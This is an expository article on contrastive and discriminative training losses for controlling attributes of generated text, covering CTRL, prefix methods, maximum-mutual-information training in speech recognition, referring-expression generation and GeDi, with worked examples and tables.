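# Contrastive training objectives for controlling attributes of generated text

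## How a language model learns to write with a chosen attribute, and what a contrastive term adds

Controllable text generation means making a language model write text with a chosen property, such as a topic, a sentiment, a style or the absence of abuse. An aspect is a kind of property, such as topic, and an attribute value is one setting of it, such as sports. The most direct way to control an aspect is to train the model on labeled texts, so that it writes about sports when a user supplies the sports label. A contrastive objective uses the same labels to raise the probability of each text under its own label and also to lower it under the other labels.

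The letter x stands for a text, y for an attribute value, and u for a prompt, meaning the opening words a user gives the model to continue.

### Plain conditional training

A language model gives every candidate for the next token (a word or a piece of a word) a probability that depends on the tokens before it. By the chain rule, the product of these numbers along a text of T tokens is the probability of the whole text:

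p(x) = p(x_1) · p(x_2 | x_1) · … · p(x_T | x_1 … x_{T−1})

Training adjusts the model's parameters to make this product large on real text. In practice it minimises the negative logarithm of the product, which is a sum with one term per token. A trained model writes by repeatedly drawing the next token from its distribution and adding it to the text.

A user of such a model can vary only the prompt. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) added a second means of control in *CTRL*. CTRL was a language model with 1.63 billion parameters, trained on 140 GB of text from Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg, Amazon reviews, news collections, 45 sections of Reddit and other sources. Every training sequence began with a control code, a token that named the source of the text. Further codes could follow, such as the star rating of a review or the web address of a page.

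The code changes nothing in the training procedure. It is one more token at the front, and every later prediction can draw on it, so the model learns p(x|y) where it would otherwise learn p(x). The quantity to minimise is the language-modelling loss:

L_LM = −log p(x|y) = −Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1}, y)

Training on this loss alone is plain conditional training, which was enough to produce visible control in CTRL. Given the prompt "A knife", the code for horror stories produced a scene with a scream and a spider, while the code for reviews produced a contented customer and a rating of 4.0. Web addresses that did not exist also worked as codes, because the model had learned how the parts of an address, including its date, relate to the text of a page. Keskar and colleagues also computed the likelihood of an existing text under each code and used Bayes' rule to find which source it most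 resembled. They proposed this as a way to study training data.

CTRL is now a historical model, but its method is still used. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on an open model with 11 billion active parameters, describes starting each training example with a readable string that gives its content type, language, domain and source. For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the loss covered both the string and the text. After that, the string stayed in the input but the loss covered only the text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that putting source URLs at the front of documents sped up pretraining by as much as 33%, and that including suitable metadata in the prompt made harmful outputs less common.

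How strongly will a model come to depend on such a label? Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, start from a corpus that mixes two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. A model without labels has to infer the source from the words so far:

p(x_t | context) = Σ_y p(x_t | context, y) · p(y | context)

A few sentences in the style of Reddit change the second factor, which changes the continuation. When the label is an input, the second factor drops out, so whoever writes the context can no longer influence the continuation in this way.

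Castillo and colleagues also work out how much a model can lower its training loss by using the label. The lowest possible loss is the entropy of the coming text given the context if the model ignores the label, and given both context and label if it uses them. The difference is the mutual information between text and label given the context, so training rewards attention to the label only for information the context does not already provide. Three paragraphs into a match report, for example, the label "sports" helps very little in predicting the fourth, and ignoring it at that point barely raises the loss. They keep ordinary next-token prediction as the loss on the text but splice together segments from different documents, so that the context predicts less and the label more. Their 3-billion-parameter model takes labels from a vocabulary of 844 content features, some marked as present in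 the coming segment and some as absent. It followed its labels more strongly than comparable open models followed prompts or changes to their activations.

Labels can also worsen performance. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested them on artificial languages with known grammars. Labels improved performance on tasks with prompts long enough to reveal the text's hidden properties, but worsened it on tasks with shorter prompts.

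### The discriminative loss and its gradient

For a sports article, L_LM depends only on the article's probability under the label "sports", not on its probability under "business". A model could therefore do well on L_LM while giving the article almost the same probability under both labels, and a user who switched labels would notice little change in the generated text.

Qian, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Natural Language Generation with Contrastive Prefixes*, put the missing comparison into a second loss. They trained prefixes, small sets of vectors that go in front of the input of a frozen model, with one prefix per attribute value. Bayes' rule turns the likelihoods under the different prefixes into a posterior, the probability that the text belongs to value y:

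p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y) / Σ_y' p(y') p(x|y')

The sum runs over all values y' of the aspect, including the right one. The discriminative loss is the negative logarithm of this posterior, and training minimises a weighted sum of the two losses:

L_d = −log [ p(y) p(x|y) / Σ_y' p(y') p(x|y') ]

L = w_1 L_LM + w_2 L_d

L_d is computed from the model's own likelihoods, so it needs no separate classifier. If all attribute values are equally common, p(y) cancels. L_d takes more computation than L_LM because the model has to score each training text once under every attribute value instead of only once. With w_2 set to zero, the method of Qian and colleagues reduces to training each prefix separately.

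The gradient shows what L_d does to the model. Write s_y' for log p(y') + log p(x|y'). Then

L_d = −s_y + log Σ_y' exp(s_y')

The derivative of the second term with respect to any one s_y' is exp(s_y') divided by the whole sum, which is the posterior p(y'|x). For the right value there is also the −1 from the first term. Hence:

- for the right value y, the derivative of L_d with respect to log p(x|y) is −(1 − p(y|x));
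- for each wrong value y', the derivative with respect to log p(x|y') is +p(y'|x).

A gradient descent step on L_d pushes the likelihood of the text up under the right value with weight 1 − p(y|x), and down under each wrong value y' with weight p(y'|x). Reichl and Ruske, in *Discriminative Training for Continuous Speech Recognition*, describe the same weights in speech models as the desired posterior minus the actual one, where the desired posterior is 1 for the right value and 0 for the rest. The upward weight equals the sum of the downward weights, so if a parameter change would make the text more likely by the same factor under every value, the pushes cancel and L_d contributes nothing to that change.

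Suppose an aspect has two equally common values, and a text's log-likelihood is 2 nats lower under the rival value than under the right one. (A nat is one unit of natural logarithm, so the text is e², or about 7.4, times less likely under the rival.) The posterior of the right value is 1 / (1 + e^−2) = 0.88, and the remaining push is 0.12, upward for the right value and downward for the rival. With thirteen such rivals, each 2 nats lower, the posterior drops to 1 / (1 + 13e^−2) = 0.36, the upward push grows to 0.64, and each rival receives a downward push of about 0.05. The push grows because the rivals together now hold most of the posterior, even though none is closer to the right value than before. L_d therefore pushes much harder at the same separation when an aspect has many values, which is consistent with the large gain in topic relevance that Qian and colleagues got from it on a task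 with fourteen topics.

### Long texts and saturation

The log-likelihood of a text is a sum over its tokens, so the gap between two attribute values tends to grow with length. Suppose the log-likelihood is on average 0.04 nats per token higher under the right value, a difference of about 4% in each token's probability. Over 50 tokens the gap is 2 nats, as in the example above. Over 500 tokens it is 20 nats, and the posterior is so close to 1 that L_d saturates and has practically no gradient, even though the two conditional models still predict nearly the same words at each step.

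The usual remedy is to divide each log-likelihood by the number of tokens before it enters the posterior. The 2-nat gap over 50 tokens becomes 0.04 nats per token, the posterior becomes 1 / (1 + e^−0.04) = 0.51, and the push stays at 0.49 regardless of length.

| Tokens in the text | Total gap (nats) | Push, summed log-likelihoods | Push, averaged log-likelihoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
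| 200 | 8 | 0.0003 | 0.49 |
| 500 | 20 | 0.000000002 | 0.49 |

Averaging has its own drawback, because training then keeps widening the gap between the values long after they are well separated. To bring the averaged posterior back up to 0.88, the text would have to be an average of 2 nats per token more likely under the right value, or 100 nats over 50 tokens. Real texts about different topics share most of their words, so they differ by far less. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) reduces this problem by multiplying the average by a learned scale.

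The summed form is also sensitive to wrong labels. If an annotator has filed a long business article under sports, the model may score "business" 20 nats above "sports", making the weight 1 − p(y|x) almost exactly 1. If the correctly labelled texts around it have weights near zero, the mislabelled one dominates the gradient. Reichl and Ruske point to this sensitivity in speech models. In their experiments on recognising German speech sounds, another criterion, which concentrates on borderline cases, was more stable and more accurate.

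### When the extra term changes the result

With unlimited capacity and data, L_d adds nothing to plain conditional training. The average of L_LM is lowest when the model's p(x|y) equals the true distribution of texts with value y, and the average of L_d is lowest when the model's posterior equals the true posterior. Bayes' rule gives the true posterior from the true p(x|y) and the true shares p(y), so a model that minimises L_LM also minimises L_d and any weighted sum of the two.

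The argument applies only to the summed form, because the true distributions do not in general minimise the averaged form. In the 50-token example, the true posterior is 0.88 but the averaged one is 0.51, so a model can lower its loss by exaggerating the differences between attribute values beyond what real texts show. Dividing by length therefore fixes saturation but loses the shared optimum.

Real models have limited capacity, and a prefix on a frozen model has very little. The prefixes of Qian and colleagues had between 0.2% and 2% as many parameters as GPT-2, the 2019 language model they controlled. When no setting of the parameters reproduces the true distributions, minimising the two losses can lead to different approximations. Bishop and Lasserre (2007), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, point out more generally that any benefit of discriminative training must come from a mismatch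 between the model and the process that produced the data.

The nature of the compromise follows from rearranging the definition of L_d. With p(x) for the likelihood of the text averaged over all values, Σ_y' p(y') p(x|y'),

L_LM = L_d − log p(x) + log p(y)

The last term is a constant, since the shares of the labels do not depend on the model. Plain conditional training therefore already contains the discriminative loss at full weight, plus a term that favours text that is likely overall. In the two-value example, L_d pushes the right value up by 0.12 and the rival down by 0.12, while −log p(x) pushes the right value up by 0.88 and the rival up by 0.12. The two pushes on the rival cancel, so L_LM by itself does not affect the other labels. Adding w_2 L_d gives the rival a net push down, because it raises the weight on the posterior from w_1 to w_1 + w_2 while the weight on the text's overall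 likelihood stays at w_1.

The label accounts for only a small part of L_LM, which is why someone might want to shift the weights. Knowing the label can lower the loss by at most log 2 = 0.69 nats per text on average when there are two equally common values, or log 14 = 2.6 nats when there are fourteen. The total loss on a text of 50 tokens, at a perplexity of 20, is 150 nats, so the label accounts for less than half a percent of L_LM with two values and less than 2% with fourteen. A model with limited capacity can usually lower L_LM further by getting common phrases right than by separating the attribute values, and a larger w_2 gives that separation more weight in the objective. *Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the same split as training on two tasks, where a model with enough capacity can do well at both and a small one has to do worse at one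 to do better at the other.

The effect of L_d is less clear when data is limited. A model with enough capacity can memorise a finite training set, and the memorised distribution minimises both losses on that set, just as the true distribution does on unlimited data. Any difference L_d makes is then in how the model treats texts outside the set, and the shared optimum is no reason to expect an improvement there.

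But L_d cannot replace L_LM, because it does not determine how the model writes. Suppose A and B are two models of a three-word language in which the topics sports and business are equally common.

| Word | A, sports | A, business | B, sports | B, business | Posterior of sports in A and in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| goal | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
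| market | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.25 |

Model B gives "the" a third of the probability that model A does, and gives the other two words twice the probability, under both labels. Because each word's probability changes by the same factor under both labels, the factor cancels in Bayes' rule, so the two models have the same posteriors and the same L_d on any text. If real texts follow model A, L_d averages 0.64 nats per word for both models, while L_LM averages 0.90 nats per word for A and 1.28 for B. Training on L_d alone could therefore produce either model, or a more extreme one that hardly ever writes "the".

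In its sports mode, model B writes "goal" twice as often as real sports texts do. A separate classifier for attribute relevance would probably score model B above model A, even though model B's language is worse. Judging whether a contrastive method is an improvement therefore requires perplexity or another measure of text quality as well as the relevance score.

*Discriminative models, not discriminative training* (Minka, 2005) formally explains this freedom. Fitting only p(y|x) is equivalent to fitting a larger model with independent sets of parameters for p(y|x) and p(x), so the likelihood of the texts does not constrain the parameters that L_d trains. This is harmless for a classifier, which is not used to produce text.

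### Speech recognition and classifiers

The discriminative loss was developed for speech recognition nearly thirty years before it was first used in neural text generation. A speech recogniser has to find the word sequence y that a speaker said, given the sound x. Recognisers in the 1980s computed p(x|y) with a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that moves through unseen states and emits a piece of sound at each. They then chose the y with the largest p(y) p(x|y). The standard training method was maximum likelihood, the equivalent of L_LM. *A decision theorectic formulation of a training problem in speech recognition* (Nádas, 1983) showed that, under certain assumptions, maximum likelihood was better than maximising the conditional probability of the words given the sound.

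Bahl, Brown and colleagues (1986), in *Maximum mutual information estimation of hidden Markov model parameters for speech recognition*, nevertheless chose the parameters to maximise the mutual information between sound and words, and compared the results with those of maximum likelihood. For a single pair the quantity is

log [ p(x|y) / p(x) ] = −L_d − log p(y)

As long as p(y) stays fixed during training, maximising mutual information is the same as minimising L_d. Later work often abbreviates "maximum mutual information" to MMI.

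The sum over rivals was a practical obstacle because in speech it runs over every possible word sequence. Woodland and Povey, in *Large Scale MMIE Training for Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition*, replaced it with lattices, which are compact graphs of the plausible alternatives from a first recognition pass. They prepared their recognisers for a public evaluation in March 2000. They used MMI for the reason given in the shared-optimum argument, that maximum likelihood is optimal if the model is correct, and speech does not come from a hidden Markov model. On one of their test sets, two rounds of MMI training changed the percentage of wrong words as shown below. The number of Gaussians per state measures how much detail about the sound each model could represent.

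| Hours of training speech | Gaussians per state | Maximum likelihood | After MMI | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 6 | 51.5 | 49.8 | 1.7 |
| 18 | 12 | 50.6 | 49.9 | 0.7 |
| 68 | 12 | 46.0 | 43.7 | 2.3 |
| 265 | 16 | 44.4 | 41.8 | 2.6 |

The first two rows differ only in model capacity, and the smaller model gained more, enough to match the larger one. This would be expected if the discriminative loss makes up for a poor fit. The gain also grew with the amount of data, but the models in the last two rows had more states as well, so the extra data may not explain all of the gain. Training on little data led to overfitting. With 18 hours of speech, one round of MMI cut the larger model's word error from 24.6% to 16.8% on the training speech, but only from 50.6% to 50.2% on the test set.

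Woodland and Povey also ran into a form of saturation. Log-likelihoods summed over long stretches of sound differ so much between paths through the lattice that one path tends to get nearly all the posterior probability. Scaling down the acoustic log-likelihoods left several competing paths with some of it. With this scaling, two rounds of training with the contrastive term lowered the larger 18-hour model's error from 50.6% to 49.9%. Without the scaling, the error rose to 51.3%.

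Statisticians studied the same choice for classifiers in general. A generative classifier learns p(x|y) and p(y) and applies Bayes' rule, while a discriminative one fits p(y|x) directly. Ng and Jordan's *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* compares one such pair, naive Bayes (generative) and logistic regression (discriminative). With plenty of data, the discriminative classifier has an error at least as low. But the generative one can approach its own, higher error with on the order of log n training examples, where n is the number of input features, while the discriminative one needs on the order of n. The generative classifier therefore does better with little data and the discriminative one with plenty. Xue and Titterington's *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"* uses experiments and simulations to challenge how reliable this pattern is.

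More recent evidence is mixed. Kasa and colleagues trained transformers, the networks behind current language models, from scratch as text classifiers on nine datasets. One of their generative classifiers was similar to CTRL but smaller. It was a next-token model with the label placed before the text, and it classified a text by scoring it once with each label and picking the label that scored best. With twelve layers, it beat the discriminative classifier when examples were few, and its lead shrank as the number of examples grew. With one layer, all the methods were close to chance on little data, and only the discriminative classifier improved with more. The study measured accuracy in assigning labels, which is weak evidence of how well a model writes, but the result is a reason not to assume that the two regimes hold at every model size.

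If each loss has its own strengths, a mixture may do better than either. Raina, Shen and colleagues (2003), in *Classification with Hybrid Generative/Discriminative Models*, trained most of a classifier's parameters on the likelihood of the inputs and the small remainder on the labels. Bishop and Lasserre credit Yakhnenko, Silvescu and Honavar (2005) with the weighted sum of the two log-likelihoods, which has the same form as w_1 L_LM + w_2 L_d. Lasserre, Bishop and Minka (2006), in *Principled Hybrids of Generative and Discriminative Models*, found that a blend of generative and discriminative training performed best when there were few labelled examples.

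A small experiment by Bishop and Lasserre shows why. They drew 200 points for each of two classes, in clouds stretched out horizontally, and revealed the labels of only two points per class. Their model could represent only round clouds, so it could not match the data. The purely generative fit placed its circles to cover the shape of the data as well as they could, which put the boundary between the classes at a right angle to the correct one. The purely discriminative fit used only the four labelled points, so it lost what the other 396 showed about the shape. Intermediate settings classified best. Bishop and Lasserre blended the two extremes through a prior that controls how closely Minka's two sets of parameters are tied together. They rejected the weighted sum because, they object, it does not come from maximising the likelihood of any well-defined model. Later researchers working on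 text generation kept the simpler sum and tune its weights.

### Contrast over conditions and contrast over texts

L_d compares the likelihood of the same text under the right and the wrong attribute values, which makes it a contrast over conditions. The speech recognisers were trained with this kind of contrast, with the sound held fixed and the word sequences as the conditions. *Generation and Comprehension of Unambiguous Object Descriptions* (Mao, Huang and colleagues, 2015) brought it to neural text generation under its old name, MMI training, with regions of a photograph as the conditions.

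A contrast over texts does the reverse. It holds the condition fixed, often just a prompt u, and compares a wanted text x⁺ with an unwanted text x⁻. A simple loss of this kind is

−log [ p(x⁺|u) / ( p(x⁺|u) + p(x⁻|u) ) ]

The formula resembles L_d, and its gradient has the same shape, shrinking as the gap widens. The two differ in what they require and what they leave unspecified.

A contrast over conditions needs only labeled texts. Its negative example, whose likelihood training lowers, is the same good text paired with a wrong label, so nobody has to collect bad writing. An aspect usually has only a handful of values, so the sum in the denominator can include all of them. A contrast over texts cannot include every possible text, so it uses a sample of unwanted ones, and its effect depends on which ones the sample contains. But it can teach distinctions that have no label, such as one answer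 being clearer than another, as long as someone can identify the better text.

In the three-word language, L_d is the same for models A and B because the factor that separates them depends on the word and not on the label. With the label held at sports, the probability ratio of "goal" to "market" is 3 to 1 in both models, so a contrast over these texts cannot separate them either. The ratio of "goal" to "the" is 1 to 2 in model A and 3 to 1 in model B. A contrast over texts can therefore detect that a model gives ordinary words too little probability, but only if the pairs include such words. It also has a weakness that L_d lacks. If the sports and business models have separate parameters, pairs written for sports do not change the business model, and nothing prevents the two from generating the same text.

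## Describing one object so that it is not mistaken for another

A referring expression is a description that picks out one object in a scene, such as "the man who is touching his head". It succeeds if a listener can find the object from it, which is a clearer standard than any for general captions. Mao and colleagues trained a network to write such expressions for objects in photographs. Here the text x is the description, and the condition y is a rectangular region of the photograph around the target object. The wrong conditions y' are other regions of the same photograph, so they change with every example, unlike the topics in a fixed list.

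Every photograph in Mao and colleagues' dataset, G-Ref, contained two to four objects of the target's type, so a careless description would fail to identify the target. One worker described the target, and another, who saw only the photograph and the description, clicked on the object it seemed to describe. If the click missed, a new worker wrote another description, for up to three rounds. This produced 104,560 descriptions of 54,822 objects in 26,711 photographs. Mao and colleagues also used UNC-Ref, which Tamara Berg had collected through a two-player game. Its descriptions average 3.6 words, compared with 8.4 in G-Ref.

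### Why likelihood alone produces ambiguous descriptions

Mao and colleagues' network uses an image recogniser to turn the region into 1,000 numbers and the whole photograph into another 1,000. Five more numbers give the region's position and size. A recurrent network, the usual kind of text generator before transformers, takes all 2,005 numbers as input at every step and predicts the next word. The baseline model minimises only L_LM on the human descriptions.

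For a photograph with more than one cat, the baseline wrote "a cat laying on a bed". The position numbers would have allowed it to do better, and the human descriptions it learned from were meant to be unambiguous. But most of the words in a description fit either cat, and people single out a cat in many ways, by its place, its colour, its pose or what lies next to it. The probability of a distinguishing ending is spread over all of these, while the bland ending gains probability from every photograph of a cat on a bed. To write, the model then searches for the single most probable sentence. Suppose it has learned these probabilities:

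| Description | Given the left cat | Given the right cat | Posterior of the left cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| a cat laying on a bed | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| a cat laying on the left | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.95 |

The search returns the first sentence for the left cat, although that sentence fits the right cat equally well. L_LM does not compare the two columns, so it does not penalize the tie in the first row.

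### The softmax loss and the margin loss

Mao and colleagues tried two losses that make the comparison. The softmax loss is the discriminative loss L_d with all regions equally likely to be the target:

L_softmax = −log [ p(x|y) / Σ_y' p(x|y') ]

Training requires one copy of the network for each region, all with the same weights. Mao and colleagues compared the target with only five randomly chosen other regions at each step so that the data for a photograph would fit in the graphics processor's memory.

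In the human description "a cat laying on the left", the first four words are about equally likely for both cats, so raising their probability for one region and lowering it for the other mostly cancels out in the shared weights. But the network can use the position numbers to make "left" more likely for one cat and less likely for the other. Training therefore strengthens the link between position and the word "left", and with enough training, the second sentence in the table becomes more likely than the first for the left cat.

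The softmax loss is L_d alone, with no separate likelihood term to keep the language natural. The max-margin loss keeps that term and adds a penalty:

L_margin = −log p(x|y) + λ max(0, M − log p(x|y) + log p(x|y'))

Here y' is a single rival region drawn at random, M is the gap in log-likelihood that the model should reach, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose M and λ are both 1, and the description's log-likelihood is 0.5 nats higher under the right region than under the rival. The penalty is then 0.5. A gradient step pushes the log-likelihood up under the right region with weight 2, one from each term of the loss, and down under the rival with weight 1. Once the gap reaches 1 nat, the penalty is zero and only the upward push of weight 1 from the likelihood term remains. With the same two regions, the softmax loss would push with weight 0.38 at a gap of 0.5 and 0.27 at a gap of 1,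 and its weight would never reach zero.

Mao and colleagues preferred the margin form because it needs only two copies of the network, one for each region. Each sentence therefore takes less memory, so more sentences fit into a batch, which makes the gradient more stable. The margin form also scored slightly better, but the two losses differ in the likelihood term, the number of rival regions and the shape of the penalty, so the scores don't show which of these helped.

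### Easy and hard negatives

The choice of negatives, the objects or regions contrasted with the target, mattered more than the choice of loss. Easy negatives are any other objects in the photograph, and hard negatives are objects of the same type as the target. A third option is to use regions that an object detector has proposed and labelled with the target's type. A working system would have to choose from regions like these because it would have no hand-drawn bounding boxes.

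Mao and colleagues compared the options on the UNC-Ref validation set. In the table, precision is the share of descriptions for which the model picked the right region by applying Bayes' rule to its own likelihoods.

| Training | Human descriptions, true regions | Human descriptions, detected regions | Model's own descriptions, true regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 0.654 | 0.478 | 0.803 |
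| Margin, easy negatives | 0.677 | 0.492 | 0.851 |
| Margin, hard negatives | 0.699 | 0.503 | 0.857 |
| Margin, detected negatives | 0.695 | 0.511 | 0.848 |
| Softmax, detected negatives | 0.689 | 0.502 | 0.848 |

In tests on human descriptions with true regions, hard negatives gave about twice the gain of easy ones. This fits the form of the loss, because a description of a cat is already very unlikely for a lamp. The gap therefore exceeds M, and a training step that samples the lamp as the negative does not help the model learn to tell objects apart.

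Mao and colleagues chose the margin loss with detected negatives as their full model before evaluating it on G-Ref. On the G-Ref test set, it improved precision on human descriptions over the baseline from 0.545 to 0.606 with true regions and from 0.406 to 0.446 with detected ones. This split was by object, so the same photograph could appear in both training and test data. A second split by photograph gave a similar gain, from 0.407 to 0.451 with detected regions. The baseline and the full model have the same architecture and number of parameters, so the comparison is a fairly clean test of the loss.

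### What a model's success with its own descriptions can hide

Precision on human descriptions measures how well a model understands descriptions, not how well it writes them. To test writing automatically, Mao and colleagues had each model describe an object and then use that description to find it. Every model did much better on its own descriptions than on human ones, as the last column of the table shows. This may be partly because the generated descriptions were shorter, at 6.0 words on average. But the same network also writes and reads the descriptions, so if it calls every dog a cat, it will still find the dog even though the description would mislead a person. The test also uses the same posterior that contrastive training raises.

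Human judges compared machine descriptions of 1,000 test objects with human ones, without being told which was which. The share judged at least as good as the human description rose from 15.9% for the baseline to 20.4% for the full model. This is evidence that contrastive training improved the descriptions, though about four in five of the full model's descriptions were still judged worse than the human ones.

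A separate experiment by Mao and colleagues shows one way to guard against descriptions that work only for the model that wrote them. They trained a model on descriptions of half of the objects and used it to generate descriptions of the rest. They kept a new description only if every model in a separately trained group identified the right object from it. Adding these descriptions to the training data raised precision on human descriptions in the G-Ref validation set from 0.561 to 0.577 with true regions. *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (2021) later supported the use of a group, reporting that speakers trained against one overconfident listener model developed conventions that failed with other listeners, while speakers trained against a group avoided this.

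*Modeling Context in Referring Expressions* (2016) checks the original result more directly. It reimplements both the baseline and the contrastive model. People then clicked on the object they thought each machine description meant. RefCOCO is another name for UNC-Ref, and RefCOCO+ is a similar dataset whose players could not use location words. Each cell gives the percentage for the baseline, then for the contrastive model.

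| Test set | Model finds the object from a human description | People find the object from the model's description | Photographs where two objects get the same description |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO, people | 63.2 → 71.7 | 62.4 → 65.8 | 15.6 → 11.6 |
| RefCOCO, other objects | 64.2 → 71.1 | 65.0 → 68.3 | 16.4 → 11.7 |
| RefCOCO+, people | 48.7 → 58.4 | 49.2 → 49.8 | 28.7 → 21.1 |
| RefCOCO+, other objects | 42.1 → 51.2 | 42.0 → 45.4 | 46.3 → 26.4 |

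Contrastive training improved the model's ability to identify the described object by 7 to 10 points, but it improved people's ability to do so from the model's descriptions by only 1 to 3 points. A large gain in the posterior is therefore a poor predictor of how much the generated text improves. Word overlap with human descriptions is also a poor predictor, since these scores mostly stayed level or fell slightly even as people found the right object more often.

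The same work also tried giving the network the differences between the target and similar objects as an extra input, without any contrastive loss. People found the object from this network's descriptions 68.3%, 74.9%, 55.2% and 43.7% of the time on the four test sets, better than with the contrastive loss on all but the last. So some of the baseline's ambiguity came from poor information about similar objects, and a new loss cannot supply that information.

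### A speaker who considers the listener

Mao and colleagues explain their loss in terms of a speaker and a listener, following *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Generating Spatial Descriptions* (Golland, Liang and Klein, 2010). A reflex speaker goes straight from the target to a description, while a rational speaker uses a model of the listener to pick the description most likely to lead that listener to the target.

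Suppose the target is a vase on a table, and both are to the right of a chair. "Right of the chair" is true of the vase and the table, while "on the table" is true only of the vase. A reflex speaker, who picks a true description at random, uses each half the time. If the listener guesses among the objects that fit, the listener finds the vase with probability ½ · ½ + ½ · 1 = ¾. A rational speaker always says "on the table", so the listener always finds the vase. In Golland and colleagues' experiment with furnished rooms, human listeners found the target 38.4% of the time with a reflex speaker trained on human descriptions, 52.6% with a rational speaker built on a trained listener model, and 41.4% with human speakers limited to the same simple phrases.

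L_d fits this picture closely. It is the negative log-probability that a listener who applies Bayes' rule to the speaker's own likelihoods will choose the target. But this listener is used only during training. When the trained model of Mao and colleagues generates a description, it searches for the most probable one for the region, as the baseline does, without computing how likely the listener would be to choose the target. In this sense it is still a reflex speaker, although it was trained with a listener. Generation takes no more computation than the baseline's, but the model doesn't check whether its description is ambiguous. The loss doesn't check this during training either, because it scores human descriptions, not the model's own.

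Andreas and Klein (2016), in *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers*, moved the listener to the moment of writing. Their speaker learned from ordinary captions, with no contrastive term. It drew many candidate captions for a target picture, and a separate listener model scored how well each one distinguished the target from a second picture. The system chose the candidate with the highest value of

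p_speaker(x|y)^λ · p_listener(y|x)^(1−λ)

The speaker term is needed because the sentence the listener scores highest could be one that no person would say. It has the same role as the likelihood term in the margin loss. People picked the right picture 81% of the time, compared with 69% for an earlier method. Considering more candidate sentences improves accuracy but takes more computation for every description. In a preliminary test, accuracy was 66% with one candidate, 83% with 100 and 85% with 1,000.

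*A Joint Speaker-Listener-Reinforcer Model for Referring Expressions* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2016) combines training with checking. It keeps the margin over regions and adds a smaller margin over texts, which makes the right description more likely for an object than a description of something else. It also trains a listener alongside the speaker and rewards the speaker for sampled descriptions that a separate model matches to the target. On the RefCOCO images of people, human listeners found the right person 68.8% of the time with the contrastive speaker alone and 74.1% with the additions. Using the trained listener to choose among candidate descriptions raised this to 77.0%.

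### Later vision-language models

Larger models still had this problem. In *Vision-Language Models Are Not Pragmatically Competent in Referring Expression Generation*, Ma, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested general models that take images and text, including OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024. People found the object from GPT-4o's descriptions 59.8% of the time, compared with about 90% for human descriptions. GPT-4o reached 83.3% when the object was the only one of its class in the picture, but 48.1% when there were others, so its main difficulty was distinguishing an object from others of the same class. A machine listener agreed with people on only about two-thirds of the descriptions.

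Recent training methods often reward a model when a listener can identify the object from its description. This addresses ambiguity in the model's own output, which L_d does not. Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, applied such a reward to Molmo, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Success with human listeners rose from 75.2% to 86.0%, but the average description grew from 15.4 words to 18.1. People's descriptions averaged only 3.4 words and succeeded 92.5% of the time. Mao and colleagues' contrastive model also tended to write longer descriptions than the baseline. Neither objective penalizes length, and an extra detail often helps to rule out a similar object.

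To shorten the descriptions, Wright and Suhr trained a listener to predict where a person would look after each word and rewarded words that moved the gaze towards the target. This cut the average description to 4.0 words and left the success rate almost unchanged at 75.5%. A looser reward, given if the gaze reached the target at any point, produced a success rate of 80.0% with an average of 9.5 words.

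The choice of listener still mattered. One speaker, trained with an ordinary machine listener that rewarded only the words up to its first correct guess, ended up giving two-word descriptions. On a measure that combines success and brevity, this speaker beat the untrained Molmo when a different machine model was the listener. It did worse than Molmo when the listeners were people, who found the object only 66.8% of the time.

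## GeDi: conditional language models trained partly as classifiers

An aspect such as sentiment has the same few competing values for every text, whereas the regions of a photograph differ from one photograph to the next, so a model can learn each value of the aspect as a fixed code. In 2020, Krause and colleagues trained models of this kind with a method called GeDi (short for "generative discriminator"). GeDi starts from a language model that reads a control code before each text, as CTRL did, and adds the discriminative loss so that the model also learns to classify texts.

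A model trained this way can generate text itself or steer a larger model trained without the codes. Krause and colleagues designed GeDi for steering but also tested direct generation. The contrastive term clearly helped when the model generated text itself, and had mixed effects when it steered another model.

### The hybrid loss

For a text of T tokens, the loss is

L = λ L_LM / T + (1 − λ) L_d

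L_d = −log [ p(y) p(x|y)^(α/T) / Σ_y' p(y') p(x|y')^(α/T) ]

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and λ = 1 leaves only plain conditional training. The main sentiment experiments used λ = 0.6. In L_d, the exponent 1/T turns the text's total log-likelihood into a per-token average. This average is multiplied by α, a scalar learned along with the model's other parameters.

Krause and colleagues give a toy example in a post about the method. The sentence "It was amazing, I loved it!" has a loss of 2.4 nats per token after the positive code and 2.9 after the negative one. With α = 1, the gap of 0.5 gives the positive code a posterior of 1 / (1 + e^−0.5) = 0.62. With α = 5, the scaled gap is 2.5 and the posterior is 0.92. Training can therefore lower L_d on correctly classified texts by raising α, without widening the gap between the two losses.

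Both parts of the loss contain a factor of 1/T, so their balance for a given posterior does not depend on the text's length. In the toy example, with α = 5 and λ = 0.6, a training step raises the text's log-likelihood under the positive code with weight 0.75/T and lowers it under the negative code with weight 0.15/T. With λ = 1, the weights would be 1/T and zero.

### How the exponent pushes the model past the data

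Suppose an aspect has two equally common values, and let R be the true likelihood ratio of a text, meaning how many times more likely the text is under the right value than under the rival. The true posterior odds are then also R. The model's odds are its own likelihood ratio raised to the power α/T. On average, L_d is lowest when the model's posterior equals the true one, so

( p(x|y) / p(x|y') )^(α/T) = R

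p(x|y) / p(x|y') = R^(T/α)

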